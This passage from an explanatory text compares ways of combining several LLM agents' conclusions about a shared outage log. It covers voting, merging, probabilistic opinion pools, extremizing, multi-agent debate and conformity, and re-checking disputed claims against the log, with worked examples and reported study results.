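Merging greatly improved the two Llama models' results, made little difference to the Qwen models and made GPT-5 worse at preserving contrast. The researchers also read the summaries for 50 films and found a similar improvement in the Llama models. But the merging method used a 72-billion-parameter model to read all the reviews, while the small models in the first column read the raw reviews themselves, so some of the gain probably came from better reading rather than from merging.

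The test is also only indirect evidence about logs. Merging differs most from voting when a rule connects the claims, as one connects p, q and r, but no such rule connects a film's script and its pacing. There is also no true answer to whether the pacing was good, so the scores measure how faithfully a summary reflects the critics.

Averaging the tied results would be a mistake with the outage log, though it may suit film reviews, where "mixed" is a sensible verdict. The average of the three tied scenarios is 2/3 for p, 2/3 for q and 1/3 for r, the same as the shares of agents that accepted each claim. A program that rounded these averages would accept p and q but reject r, the contradiction that merging was meant to prevent.

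## Combining probabilities drawn from the same evidence

The averages 2/3 for p, 2/3 for q and 1/3 for r are consistent as probabilities, and they mean that each of the three agents' accounts has a one in three chance of being right. They break the rule linking the claims only if a program rounds them. A system can therefore avoid some of the trouble with voting by having agents report probabilities and storing them in the shared state.

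Suppose A gives q a probability of 0.8, B gives it 0.2 and C gives it 0.6. The average is 0.53, which shows how weak the evidence is, while a two-to-one vote would hide this. The average is also more useful than the vote for deciding what to do. If p is practically certain, r also has a probability of about 0.53. With the same downtime figures as before, withdrawing the release saves about 22 minutes of downtime on average.

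Averaging is only one way to combine probabilities, though, and the right way depends on where the agents got them.

### Three pools

Statisticians call a rule for combining probabilities an opinion pool. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) compares three. Let P<sub>i</sub> be the probability that agent i assigns to a claim, O<sub>i</sub> that probability expressed as odds, and O<sub>0</sub> the agents' shared prior odds. The weights w<sub>i</sub> add up to 1.

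$$\text{Linear:} \quad P = \sum_i w_i P_i$$

$$\text{Geometric:} \quad O = \prod_i O_i^{\,w_i}$$

$$\text{Multiplicative:} \quad O = O_0 \prod_i \frac{O_i}{O_0}$$

The linear pool is a weighted average. The geometric pool averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back. The multiplicative pool starts from the prior and multiplies in every agent's likelihood ratio, because O<sub>i</sub>/O<sub>0</sub> is how far the evidence moved agent i. (With more than two scenarios, the last two pools work on the probability of each scenario and rescale the results to add up to 1.)

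Suppose three agents start from a prior of 0.5 for q, read the same log and each reach 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. The linear and geometric pools both give 0.8. The multiplicative pool gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 0.985, because it counts the log three times.

That answer would be right if each agent had read a different piece of evidence. Say the service had failed three times, each agent had one error trace, and each trace was four times as likely if the changed code was at fault. If the traces were independent in other respects, someone who saw all three should reach 64 to 1. Dietrich and List argue that the choice depends on whether the opinions rest on shared or private information. If everyone has the same information and reaches the same probability, the group has no reason to reach a different one. If each has private information, the group knows more than any member, and its probability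 should be more extreme than theirs.

Agreement makes a misreading less likely, as with the two agents that were each right 90% of the time. That helps with p, which the log settles, but the 0.8 for q measures how strongly the log supports q. Three careful readings make it more certain that entry 23 supports 0.8, but they don't make the entry stronger evidence. A single reported probability can combine doubt about whether the agent read the log correctly with doubt that would remain after a correct reading, and none of the three pools can separate them.

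### Pooling before or after a new entry

A new log entry may arrive after a system has pooled the agents' probabilities. The system can update the pooled probability, or have each agent update its own and then pool again. If both methods always give the same result, pooling commutes with learning.

Take two agents that give q probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and a new entry that is four times as likely if q is true. The average of 0.5 and 0.1 is 0.3, or odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying by 4 gives 12 to 7, a probability of 0.63. If the agents update first, they reach 0.80 and 0.31, and the average is 0.55. This table shows all three pools, with equal weights and an even prior:

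| Pool | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Geometric | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Multiplicative | 0.31 | 0.64 |

With the geometric pool, updating on a new entry before or after pooling gives the same result, because the pool's weights add up to 1. If the entry multiplies each of two agents' odds by 4, the pool raises each factor to the power of one half, so the pooled odds grow by 2 × 2 = 4. The multiplicative pool instead multiplies the odds by 4 × 4 = 16, which counts the entry once for each agent that read it.

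The linear pool fails because it keeps the agents' weights fixed when the new entry arrives. The agent at 0.5 thought the entry more likely than the other agent did, so the entry is evidence that this agent is more reliable. If the system raised that agent's weight from 0.50 to 0.66 after the entry arrived, averaging would give 0.63 by either route. This adjustment requires the probability that each agent gave the entry.

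Dietrich and List point out that if the order of merging opinions and updating on new evidence matters, someone can influence the group's opinion by choosing when to disclose a piece of information. In an automated system, this can happen unintentionally, because the shared state could depend on whether the merge ran before or after entry 41 arrived.

The geometric pool's guarantee assumes that all agents agree on the new entry's likelihood ratio. That is reasonable for a timestamp, but A and B disagree about what a trace like entry 23 indicates. For such an entry, there is no shared ratio with which to update the pooled probability, so each agent has to update its own probability and the system has to pool the results again.

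### The price of each rule

One agent can veto the rest in a geometric pool. If any agent gives a claim a probability of zero, the pooled probability is zero whatever the others think, and if another agent gives it 1, the pool has no answer at all. Extreme figures short of zero also have a large effect. Suppose A and B give p a probability of 0.99, and C, having misread the offset in entry 17, gives it something much lower:

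| C's probability for p | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 0.001 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 0.000001 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.66 | 0 |

The geometric pool handles C's mistake better than the average does as long as C leaves some room for doubt. A simple protection is to limit how extreme a probability can be. For example, the forecasting agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) cannot submit a probability below 0.02 or above 0.98.

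The result of a geometric pool also depends on how the system divides up the possibilities. Suppose one agent gives claims p and q a probability of 0.9 each, the other gives them 0.1 each, and both agents treat the claims as independent. Their probabilities that both claims are true are then 0.81 and 0.01. Pooling over the four combinations of true and false for p and q gives a probability of 0.25 that both are true, while pooling 0.81 and 0.01 directly gives 0.17. A linear pool gives 0.41 both ways.

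The linear pool's main strength is that its pooled probabilities are always consistent with one another, even though each depends only on the agents' probabilities for that claim. Voting can't achieve this without copying one agent or always reversing one. The linear pool avoids this problem because probabilities can take values between 0 and 1. Dietrich and List report that the problem returns, under certain conditions, if the shared state allows only a fixed set of values, such as multiples of 0.1.

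Averaging has other drawbacks besides depending on the order of events. In the example just given, it assigns 0.5 each to p and q and 0.41 to r, which implies that p and q are strongly linked, although neither agent thinks so. Dietrich and List conclude that an average can be defended as a fair representation of what people think, but not as the best use of their evidence.

The multiplicative pool requires the prior, and it is badly wrong if the agents share evidence. The error is larger when the prior is low. If three agents start from odds of 1 to 4 and each updates to 4 to 1 after reading the same log, the multiplicative pool gives 1,024 to 1.

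No rule has all the advantages. Genest and Zidek's 1986 paper is still the classic review of these rules. When there are more than two scenarios, linear pools are the only rules that work claim by claim and leave a unanimous opinion unchanged. But if a linear pool's weights are fixed, pooling before or after learning new evidence gives the same result only when one agent has all the weight. A designer who wants all three properties with fixed weights therefore has to copy one agent.

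### Weights, and pushing the figure outward

A linear pool can give more weight to more reliable agents, as a vote can, but each agent's weight must be the same for every claim. Suppose a network specialist gives a probability of 0.8 that the network alone caused an outage, and a database specialist gives a probability of 0.7 that the database alone caused it. If the pool uses each specialist's figure for its own field, the two probabilities add up to 1.5, which is impossible because the two causes exclude each other.

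The weights in a geometric pool add up to 1 so that shared evidence counts once. Forecasters often relax this by multiplying the pooled log-odds by a constant d:

$$\log O = \frac{d}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log O_i$$

With an even prior, the agents' probabilities can be combined by averaging their log odds and multiplying the average by a factor d. Setting d above 1 is called extremizing because it pushes the result toward 0 or 1. Setting d to 1 gives the equally weighted geometric pool, and setting it to the number of agents, n, gives the multiplicative pool. For three agents at 0.8, the result is 0.8 when d is 1, 0.92 when d is √3 and 0.985 when d is 3. Choosing d therefore means judging how much separate evidence the agents hold.

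Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, cite two reasons for extremizing that Jonathan Baron and coauthors gave in 2014. The first, that forecasters hold partly separate information, doesn't apply to agents that have read the same log. The second is that individual forecasts tend to be too close to 0.5, because an agent whose honest figure is 0.97, for example, has little room to err upward and a lot of room to err downward. This could apply to agents with shared evidence, but it depends on the agents' habits, which a designer can test on past cases.

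### Are the agents' probabilities any good?

An agent's stated probabilities are calibrated if, for instance, the claims it puts at 0.7 turn out true 70% of the time. Nearly all recent tests with LLMs use questions about future events, such as whether a company will announce something by a given date. These differ from claims about a past outage, but anyone can check the answers later.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same text for each of 568 questions that had already resolved. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 8 percentage points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 15 for Gemini. All three leaned toward "yes" by 7 to 14 points. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so by the formula used for votes, the three forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

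The figure of 0.77 reflects unpredictable outcomes as well as shared misjudgment, because Spiro defines an error as the stated probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). If two agents gave 0.7 to every question and 70% of the answers were yes, they would be perfectly calibrated, yet their errors would correlate perfectly. Averaging can't cancel either source of error, so the warning to designers still holds.

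These models are old, but newer ones also resemble one another. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, scored every allowed way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities. The best team included Grok 4, which was third in accuracy on its own but differed more from the others. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. The researchers chose and scored the best team on the same questions, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

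### Which pool works best for LLMs?

Most of these tests use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25.

The geometric pool has the better theoretical case for shared evidence, but the experiments don't clearly favor it. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 LLMs, without web search, about 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended. The plain average scored 0.313, worse than answering 0.5 every time. The geometric pool did worse still because it is usually more extreme than the average (0.99 and 0.6 average to 0.80 but pool geometrically to 0.92), which hurts its score when the models are confident and wrong. Murphy combined five runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro that used web search and found a small advantage for the geometric pool. The theory assumes that the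 agents' probabilities are sound, and averaging is safer if they aren't.

Learned weights help more than the choice of pool. Peng and colleagues tested whether pairs of forecasters from 16 groups could match the best single forecaster in their group, which was excluded from the pairs. Of 1,121 pairs, 6% did so with an equally weighted average, 28% with an average whose weights were fitted to earlier results, and 7% with a fitted geometric pool. The fitted weights in the average did not have to add up to 1, so they could also lower every probability, which is useful if models lean toward "yes". Peng and colleagues found that correcting single forecasters in a similar way doesn't generally explain the gain.

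On Douven's 94 questions, learned weights improved the score from 0.313 to 0.241, which is barely better than answering 0.5 every time. The size of a model's weight was more closely related to how much its errors differed from the other models' errors than to its accuracy. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, meaning that the pooled probability falls when that model's probability rises. This can correct a known bias, but 15 weights fitted to 160 questions could also reflect chance.

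Sometimes the best agent should decide alone. In a test of predictions about new ventures in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than both an average of 20 LLMs and an average of the top three.

### Averages against supervisors

Instead of using a formula, a system can give all the forecasts to another agent and ask it to reconcile them. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested this at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents searched the news separately and each made a forecast. These are the Brier scores for different ways of combining the ten:

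| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Supervisor picks one of the ten | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor reads all ten and gives its own figure | 0.1168 |
| Plain average | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor runs new searches on the points in dispute | 0.1125 |
| Plain average, pushed outward with d = √3 | 0.1076 |

Supervisors that only reread the forecasts did worse than the average, and the researchers noticed that these supervisors gave too much weight to outliers. The supervisor that beat the average searched for more evidence. The system used its forecast only when it was highly confident, and otherwise used the average. The gain was small and may not be reliable. In preliminary tests, Murphy found that a similar supervisor, also allowed to search, did worse than a plain average.

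Extremizing helped more than the supervisor did. Alur and colleagues think this is because LLMs hedge toward 0.5. But their agents had searched separately and so held partly different evidence, which is the other justification for extremizing. The test can't separate the two explanations.

The closest test of agents with shared evidence suggests the opposite. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini 250 questions from a prediction market, each with a fixed set of up to 20 documents. The average of five runs scored 0.1965, a version of Alur's supervisor with ten agents scored 0.1897, and three agents that debated before averaging scored 0.1815. Answering every question with 23.2%, the actual share of "yes" outcomes, would have scored better than all three, at 0.1782. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody knew that share in advance,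 but agents with up to 20 relevant documents ought to beat a constant answer.

Li and colleagues then gave half of the documents to all three agents and divided the rest among them. Without discussion, the average of the three forecasts scored 0.1698. The instructions also differed from those in the five-run test, so the division may not explain the whole gain. Dividing the outage log would also be risky, because entries 14 and 17 settle p only when read together.

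Li and colleagues also moved every average forecast toward 0.30, halfway if it was higher and a fifth of the way if it was lower, so that 0.80 became 0.55. This improved the score of the debating agents, which had all read the same documents, from 0.1815 to 0.1650. The researchers had chosen these settings using the same 250 questions on which they measured the improvement, but the correction also helped their divided-evidence system on a separate set of 231 questions.

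One team improved its results by making forecasts more extreme, and another by making them less extreme. Murphy found no clear overall gain from a fitted correction with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests used different models, questions and evidence. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends that tests of multi-agent forecasting report how much evidence the agents shared.

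A company that wants to correct its agents' probabilities should therefore fit the correction to its own confirmed outages. Twenty labeled questions were enough to identify the best agent in Berti-Equille's tests, but they would be too few to fit this correction. If a perfectly calibrated agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of 20 claims, anywhere from 13 to 19 of them could easily turn out true.

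## Letting the agents argue before they decide

Voting, merging and pooling all work on finished conclusions, so A has no chance to tell C about the time offset in entry 17. Many systems therefore let the agents read one another's reasoning and revise their answers before a program combines them. Researchers call this multi-agent debate, although the exchange is usually more like a study group, with no assigned sides.

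Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Each agent answers the question separately and gives its reasons.
2. The program sends every agent the other agents' answers and reasons, along with its own previous response.
3. Each agent writes an updated answer with reasons. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, often two or three.
4. The program takes a majority vote on the final answers.

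In some designs, each agent reads responses from only a few of the others, while in other designs a central agent reads all the responses and writes the next answer.

### Agreement by repeated averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot published a simple model of such a discussion in 1974. Each agent holds a probability for a claim. In every round it replaces that probability with a weighted average of everyone's, its own included:

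$$b_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)$$

Here b<sub>i</sub>(t) is agent i's probability after round t, and w<sub>ij</sub> is the weight that agent i gives to agent j. Each agent's weights add up to 1 and stay the same throughout.

Suppose the log shows that claim p is true: the release was live before the first error. A and B start at 0.9, and C starts at 0.1 because it misread the offset. C writes long, confident explanations, so A and B each give half their weight to C and keep half for their own view. C gives itself a weight of 0.8 and each of the others 0.1.

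| Round | A and B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Limit | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The agents end in complete agreement that p is probably false. If each had given equal weight to all three, they would have agreed on 0.63 after one round.

The final value is a weighted average of the starting probabilities. Agent j's share s<sub>j</sub> of that average satisfies

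$$s_j = \sum_i s_i\, w_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j s_j = 1$$

so an agent has a large share if agents with large shares listen to it. C's share here is 5/7, and A and B have 1/7 each, which gives (0.9 + 0.9 + 5 × 0.1)/7 = 0.33. The discussion amounts to a linear pool whose weights depend on who listens to whom. The agents are sure to converge if there is at least one agent to whom everybody gives some weight. That is an easy condition to meet, and it has nothing to do with whether the agents are right.

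### What talk adds to a shared log, and what it costs

LLM agents can check each other's arguments instead of averaging their opinions. When A points out that entry 17 is in local time, two hours ahead of UTC, C can reopen the entry and subtract two hours without deciding how much to trust A. Agents that have all read the same 40 entries can't tell each other new facts about the outage, but they can point to an entry that someone skipped or an inference that doesn't follow. These mistakes can be hard to spot alone but easy to check once another agent points them out. DeGroot's model leaves this out because its weights don't depend on the reasons an agent gives.

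The log doesn't settle q, so there is no such pointer for it. If B gives way, the shared state will show three agents accepting q, though the evidence is as thin as before. The discussion will also have removed the disagreement between A and B, which was a useful sign that the claim was hard to settle.

Copying also weakens the vote. In the jury theorem's example, three independent agents are each right 70% of the time, and their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. When all three agree, they are right about 93% of the time. If they instead talk until they all adopt the answer of one agent chosen at random, they always agree, but their shared answer is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single agent's.

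Whether a debate is worth having depends on how often agents act on good pointers and how often they merely copy.

### Debate against a plain vote

In 2023, Yilun Du and coauthors had copies of one model debate and reported better answers on arithmetic and reasoning problems. Other groups soon reported gains in judging text and in machine translation. But a debate also benefits from having several agents' answers, so comparing it with a single agent can't show how much the discussion itself helped.

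Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two by also counting the votes before any discussion. They used five copies of a small open model and seven tests, covering arithmetic, word problems, medicine, logic, common sense and judgments about AI answers. These are the average accuracies when every agent could read every other:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
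| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after 3 rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Debate scored lower than voting on average, but not on every test. The Qwen agents scored 99% on arithmetic by voting immediately and 76% after two rounds of debate, and debate also lowered their score on word problems by about 5 points. On the other five tests, two rounds of debate matched the immediate vote or beat it by up to 2.7 points. Voting is especially strong on arithmetic, probably because agents that make mistakes tend to get different wrong numbers. With Llama agents, the immediate vote scored higher on five of the seven tests.

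Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a theorem. They treat an agent's belief as a set of counts. Suppose an agent has 3 counts for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so it answers correctly with probability 0.6. It then reads five answers, including its own, and adds one count for each. If the other agents are also right with probability 0.6, it can expect three right answers and two wrong ones, which brings the counts to 6 and 4 and leaves the probability at 0.6. In a given debate, all five answers may be right, which raises the probability to 0.8, or only one may be, which lowers it to 0.4, but on average the changes cancel. This makes the probability a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. The measured accuracy of individual agents was nearly flat from round to round.

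The agents in this model only count answers. Like DeGroot's agents, they never open entry 17, so the theorem shows that exchanging verdicts doesn't help on average, but it doesn't settle whether exchanging reasons does. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this theorem with a 2025 result by Hu and coauthors, who start from different assumptions and prove that a debate can do better than the initial vote.

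### Why agents change their answers

Wynn and colleagues tested groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, listed here from most to least able. Each group debated 100 questions per test for two rounds, and the researchers repeated this five times. The table gives the accuracy of the group's vote, in percent, before and after the debate. MMLU is the general-knowledge test that Berti-Equille used, CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and GSM8K contains math word problems.

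| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Across ten groups and three tests, accuracy fell in 21 of 30 comparisons, although many of the changes were within the noise. More agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than from wrong to right. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it.

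That looks like conformity, and there is other evidence for it. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports on research by Giordano De Marzo and coauthors in which LLM agents adopted the popular opinion around them without being told to. But an agent may also change its answer just because someone asked it again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that happens. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three separate conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing only the other agents' answers, and seeing their answers and reasoning.

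Agents that reconsidered alone changed 37% of their answers. When an agent kept its answer, it still switched to a peer's 29% of the time after seeing only its peers' answers. Some of these switches corrected an error. When at least one peer was right, agents switched to right answers more often than they gave right ones up, after adjusting for how many peers supported the agent's own answer.

A full debate made individual agents more accurate than reconsidering alone did, but it didn't make the majority vote more accurate. On the disputed questions, individual accuracy was 36.9% at first, 42.2% after agents reconsidered alone and 45.9% after the debate. The accuracy of the majority vote over all 4,900 questions rose from 76.2% to 77.35% after agents reconsidered alone, and was also 77.35% after the debate, which used 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, the debate corrected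 107 of the group's answers and made 107 others wrong. One likely reason the individual gains didn't improve the vote is that when an agent in the minority adopts the majority's right answer, its own score improves but the vote was already right.

Hao and colleagues also constructed peers' answers to control how many were right. An agent with four peers answered correctly 5.6% of the time when none of them was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. If B had misread the offset as well, A would have been in the position of the single correct peer. The comparison is imperfect, because a timestamp is much easier to check than an exam answer, but it suggests that A couldn't count on convincing the others.

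Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, studied when a debating agent settles on its answer. They had three copies of the same model debate questions about knowledge, morality and safety, and repeated this with Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. When an agent had changed its answer, they returned to the point just after it had read its peers' responses and forced it to answer before it wrote any reasoning. With Qwen, 65% of these forced answers matched the one the agent had gone on to give, compared with 22% when agents had changed their answers without seeing any peers. The corresponding figures were 52% and 35% for Llama, and 49% and 13% for Gemma.

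An agent's written reasoning often seems to elaborate a choice the agent had already made. Even if C's final message explains at length why it now accepts p, C may not have gone back to entry 17.

In the same experiments, debate raised accuracy over the initial vote by about one percentage point for two of the models and by a smaller, uncertain amount for the third. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than when agents reconsidered alone. In longer debates, three agents' votes were worth roughly one independent vote, while agents that reconsidered alone stayed substantially more independent. Debate therefore improved accuracy slightly but made the agents' agreement a much less useful guide to when the group might be wrong.

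### When a debate pays

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) notes that the evidence for better answers depends on the task, the form of the debate and the method it is up against. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, give a formula for working out where a gain could come from. Let V be the share of questions that the initial vote gets right, and H the share that it gets wrong even though at least one agent has the right answer. The gain from a debate is then

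$$G = H R + (1 - V - H)\, I - V L$$

R is how often the debate ends with a right answer that only a minority of agents held at the start. I is how often it ends with a right answer that no agent started with. L is how often it replaces a right answer from the vote with a wrong one.

Suppose the agents vote on 100 claims. The majority is right on 75, a minority is right on 10, and no agent is right on the other 15. If a debate corrects 4 of the 10 and 1 of the 15 but makes 3 of the 75 wrong, the number of right answers rises to 77. If it makes 6 of the 75 wrong, the number falls to 74. Because most answers start out right, making a small share of them wrong can cancel the gain from correcting a large share of those where only a minority was right. In the outage example, two of the three agents accept p, so the vote on p is already right and a debate could only leave it unchanged or make it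 wrong.

Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on eight sets of questions, where a debate among four agents averaged 74.8% and a vote among 20 separate answers averaged 71.6%. Most of that difference comes from one set of 60 questions on moral scenarios, where debate scored 50% and voting 30%. On the other seven sets, the average gain was 0.8 points. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, gained nothing from debate. In another test, the proposed answers stayed fixed and only the supporting evidence that the agents saw changed. Correct evidence shifted agents toward the right answer even though the number of votes for it stayed the same. Agents can therefore respond to reasons as well as to vote counts, and if they do so often enough, a debate can reach the right answer even when only a minority proposed it at first.

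It also helps to save debate for uncertain cases. In *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), one model classified how statements in an argument relate to each other, and debaters then argued over its classifications before a judge. Debating every case changed 249 classifications for the better and 236 for the worse. The gains were concentrated in cases where the first model had been unsure. When it had been confident, 62% of the changes were for the worse, because a debater could raise a plausible objection to a correct classification. The researchers then restricted debate to the 14% of cases where the first model was least certain.

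Debate can also help if it exposes conflicting evidence. Debating agents often share a memory that picks one fact to return when its records conflict. Kim (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, gave the debaters the conflicting records instead. This raised their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong and missed answers, by 0.34, and cut the number of planted falsehoods that fooled the group from 22 out of 122 to 7. Both groups debated, so the result is better evidence for showing agents the conflict than for having them debate it. A, B and C can already see every entry, so they would gain less from this change.

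### Eight reviewers of the same paper

Peer review at a scientific conference closely resembles the outage example, since every reviewer reads the same submission and the conference needs one decision. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had up to eight LLMs from different model families review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. They compared the LLMs with human reviewers at each stage, from separate reviews through the submitting researchers' rebuttals and a discussion to a final decision.

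Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers about as well as human reviewers agreed with one another. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would have, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. Their combined reviews still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), reading one another's reviews brought the models' ratings closer together but no closer to the human ratings. The errors the reviewers shared at the start persisted through to the decision. The DeGroot model predicts this when every agent starts with the same lean, because an average of the starting views keeps their shared lean.

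Newsroom America also describes a test in which nine AI systems made the final decision. All nine went against the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human ones. That comparison somewhat favors the human reviews, since the conference had based its own decisions on them. Human judgment can also be wrong about a paper. The main count of missed weaknesses leaves out problems that only the models noticed, and some of those may have been real. But the test shows that discussion among the models failed to bring in concerns that people had and the models lacked.

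### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to have each agent record an answer before it sees anyone else's, and to store that answer. The usual procedure already begins with separate answers, but a system that stores only the final round loses them. If the first reports of A, B and C are entries 41 to 43 of the log, a program can still count the original votes after the debate, and an engineer can see that the agents disagreed about q. Recording first answers doesn't prevent agents from conforming, however. The conference reviewers also wrote separate reviews first and still converged.

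A designer might also hide the tally so that C never learns it is outnumbered. The message experiments by Batra and colleagues suggest this would have a limited effect. They showed agents either their peers' answers without the reasoning or the reasoning without the final answers, and the reasoning had more influence, though the balance differed between models. An agent that reads two explanations for the same conclusion can also count them. Hiding the bare answers could still prevent some blind copying, since in Hao's experiment 29% of the agents that had kept their answers when reconsidering alone switched to their peers' answers after seeing them without reasoning.

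Telling agents to resist peer influence doesn't seem to help much. Wynn and colleagues promised agents a payoff for correct answers and told them to maximize it, but the agents were not significantly less likely to switch from right answers to wrong ones. Hao and colleagues discouraged agents from adopting peers' answers. Their intervention, which didn't use any knowledge of which answers were right, reduced both harmful and helpful switches, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

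Choi and colleagues instead made agents lean toward the majority. In one version, an agent whose answer matched the previous round's majority had to keep it. With two rounds, this raised the Qwen agents' average from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the 76.9% they got by voting immediately. When the researchers used the known answers to lock in every correct response, the average after five rounds was 82.9%, so agents do find right answers during a debate and then abandon them. Keeping those answers when the solution isn't known would require another way to recognize them.

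Scores fell over two, three and five rounds of debate, so stopping early limits the damage. Judging by those scores, it would often have been best to skip the debate entirely, and a system can do that for every claim on which the agents already agree. Unanimous errors would then go unchallenged, but agents that share a mistake are unlikely to talk one another out of it.

Designers most often suggest using different models as a remedy, but the results are mixed. In Wynn's tests, a group with one agent of each model gained 5.6 points on MMLU and 3.4 on GSM8K by debating, while a group of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent lost between 6.8 and 8.2 points on every test. A weaker agent can mislead the others as well as learn from them. Using different strong models may add little diversity, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when they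 come from different companies. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies on their reviewers, including using more diverse models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

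## Checking the disputed claims against the log

When A and C disagree about entry 17, the system doesn't have to weigh their opinions, because it can open entry 17. Agents that hold different evidence would first have to send it to one another. With a shared log, any program can repeat the step that an agent took and see whether it comes out the same way. The procedure works from premises to conclusions:

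1. Find the first claim on which the agents part.
2. List the log entries that each agent relied on for that claim.
3. Check those entries again, with ordinary code wherever possible.
4. Correct any claim that fails, work out again whatever depended on it, and return to step 1.

Starting with the first disputed claim saves work, since a later dispute may exist only because of an earlier one. For example, A and C disagree about r only because they disagree about p.

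### Working through the outage

All three agents' verdicts on p rely on entries 14 and 17. A few lines of code apply the offset in entry 17 and compare the two times, which settles p. The system appends the correction to the log as entry 44 and leaves C's original report, entry 43, in place.

C still accepts q and the rule that r holds if p and q both do, so its own reasoning now commits it to r. A program can apply the rule for C, which is safer than running C again because a new run might also change C's answer on q by chance.

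| | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| B | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| C, corrected | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The majority on r has flipped from rejection to acceptance, although nobody argued about r. The three majorities no longer contradict one another either.

The next dispute is over q. A and B both cite entry 23 and the release's list of changes, and both describe them correctly, so there is nothing to correct. An audit can easily pass both sides of a dispute, as Bertran and colleagues found when their audited analysts still reached different conclusions.

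With p settled, r is true exactly when q is. The answer to what caused the outage now depends on one ambiguous entry, and the new majority for r is no better supported than the two-to-one vote for q. A system that withdrew the release because the majority on r changed would be acting on A's and C's guess about a trace. The check still removed a bad reason for clearing the release. How to handle a claim that no check can settle is a separate problem.

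### Claims that carry their reasons

To correct whatever depended on a failed claim, the system needs a record of those dependencies. AI researchers wrote programs for this in the 1970s, called truth maintenance systems. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes the best known one, Jon Doyle's from 1979. In Doyle's system, each claim is either "in" (currently believed) or "out" (not believed) and has one or more justifications. A justification lists some claims that must be in and, optionally, some that must be out. A claim stays in as long as one of its justifications holds.

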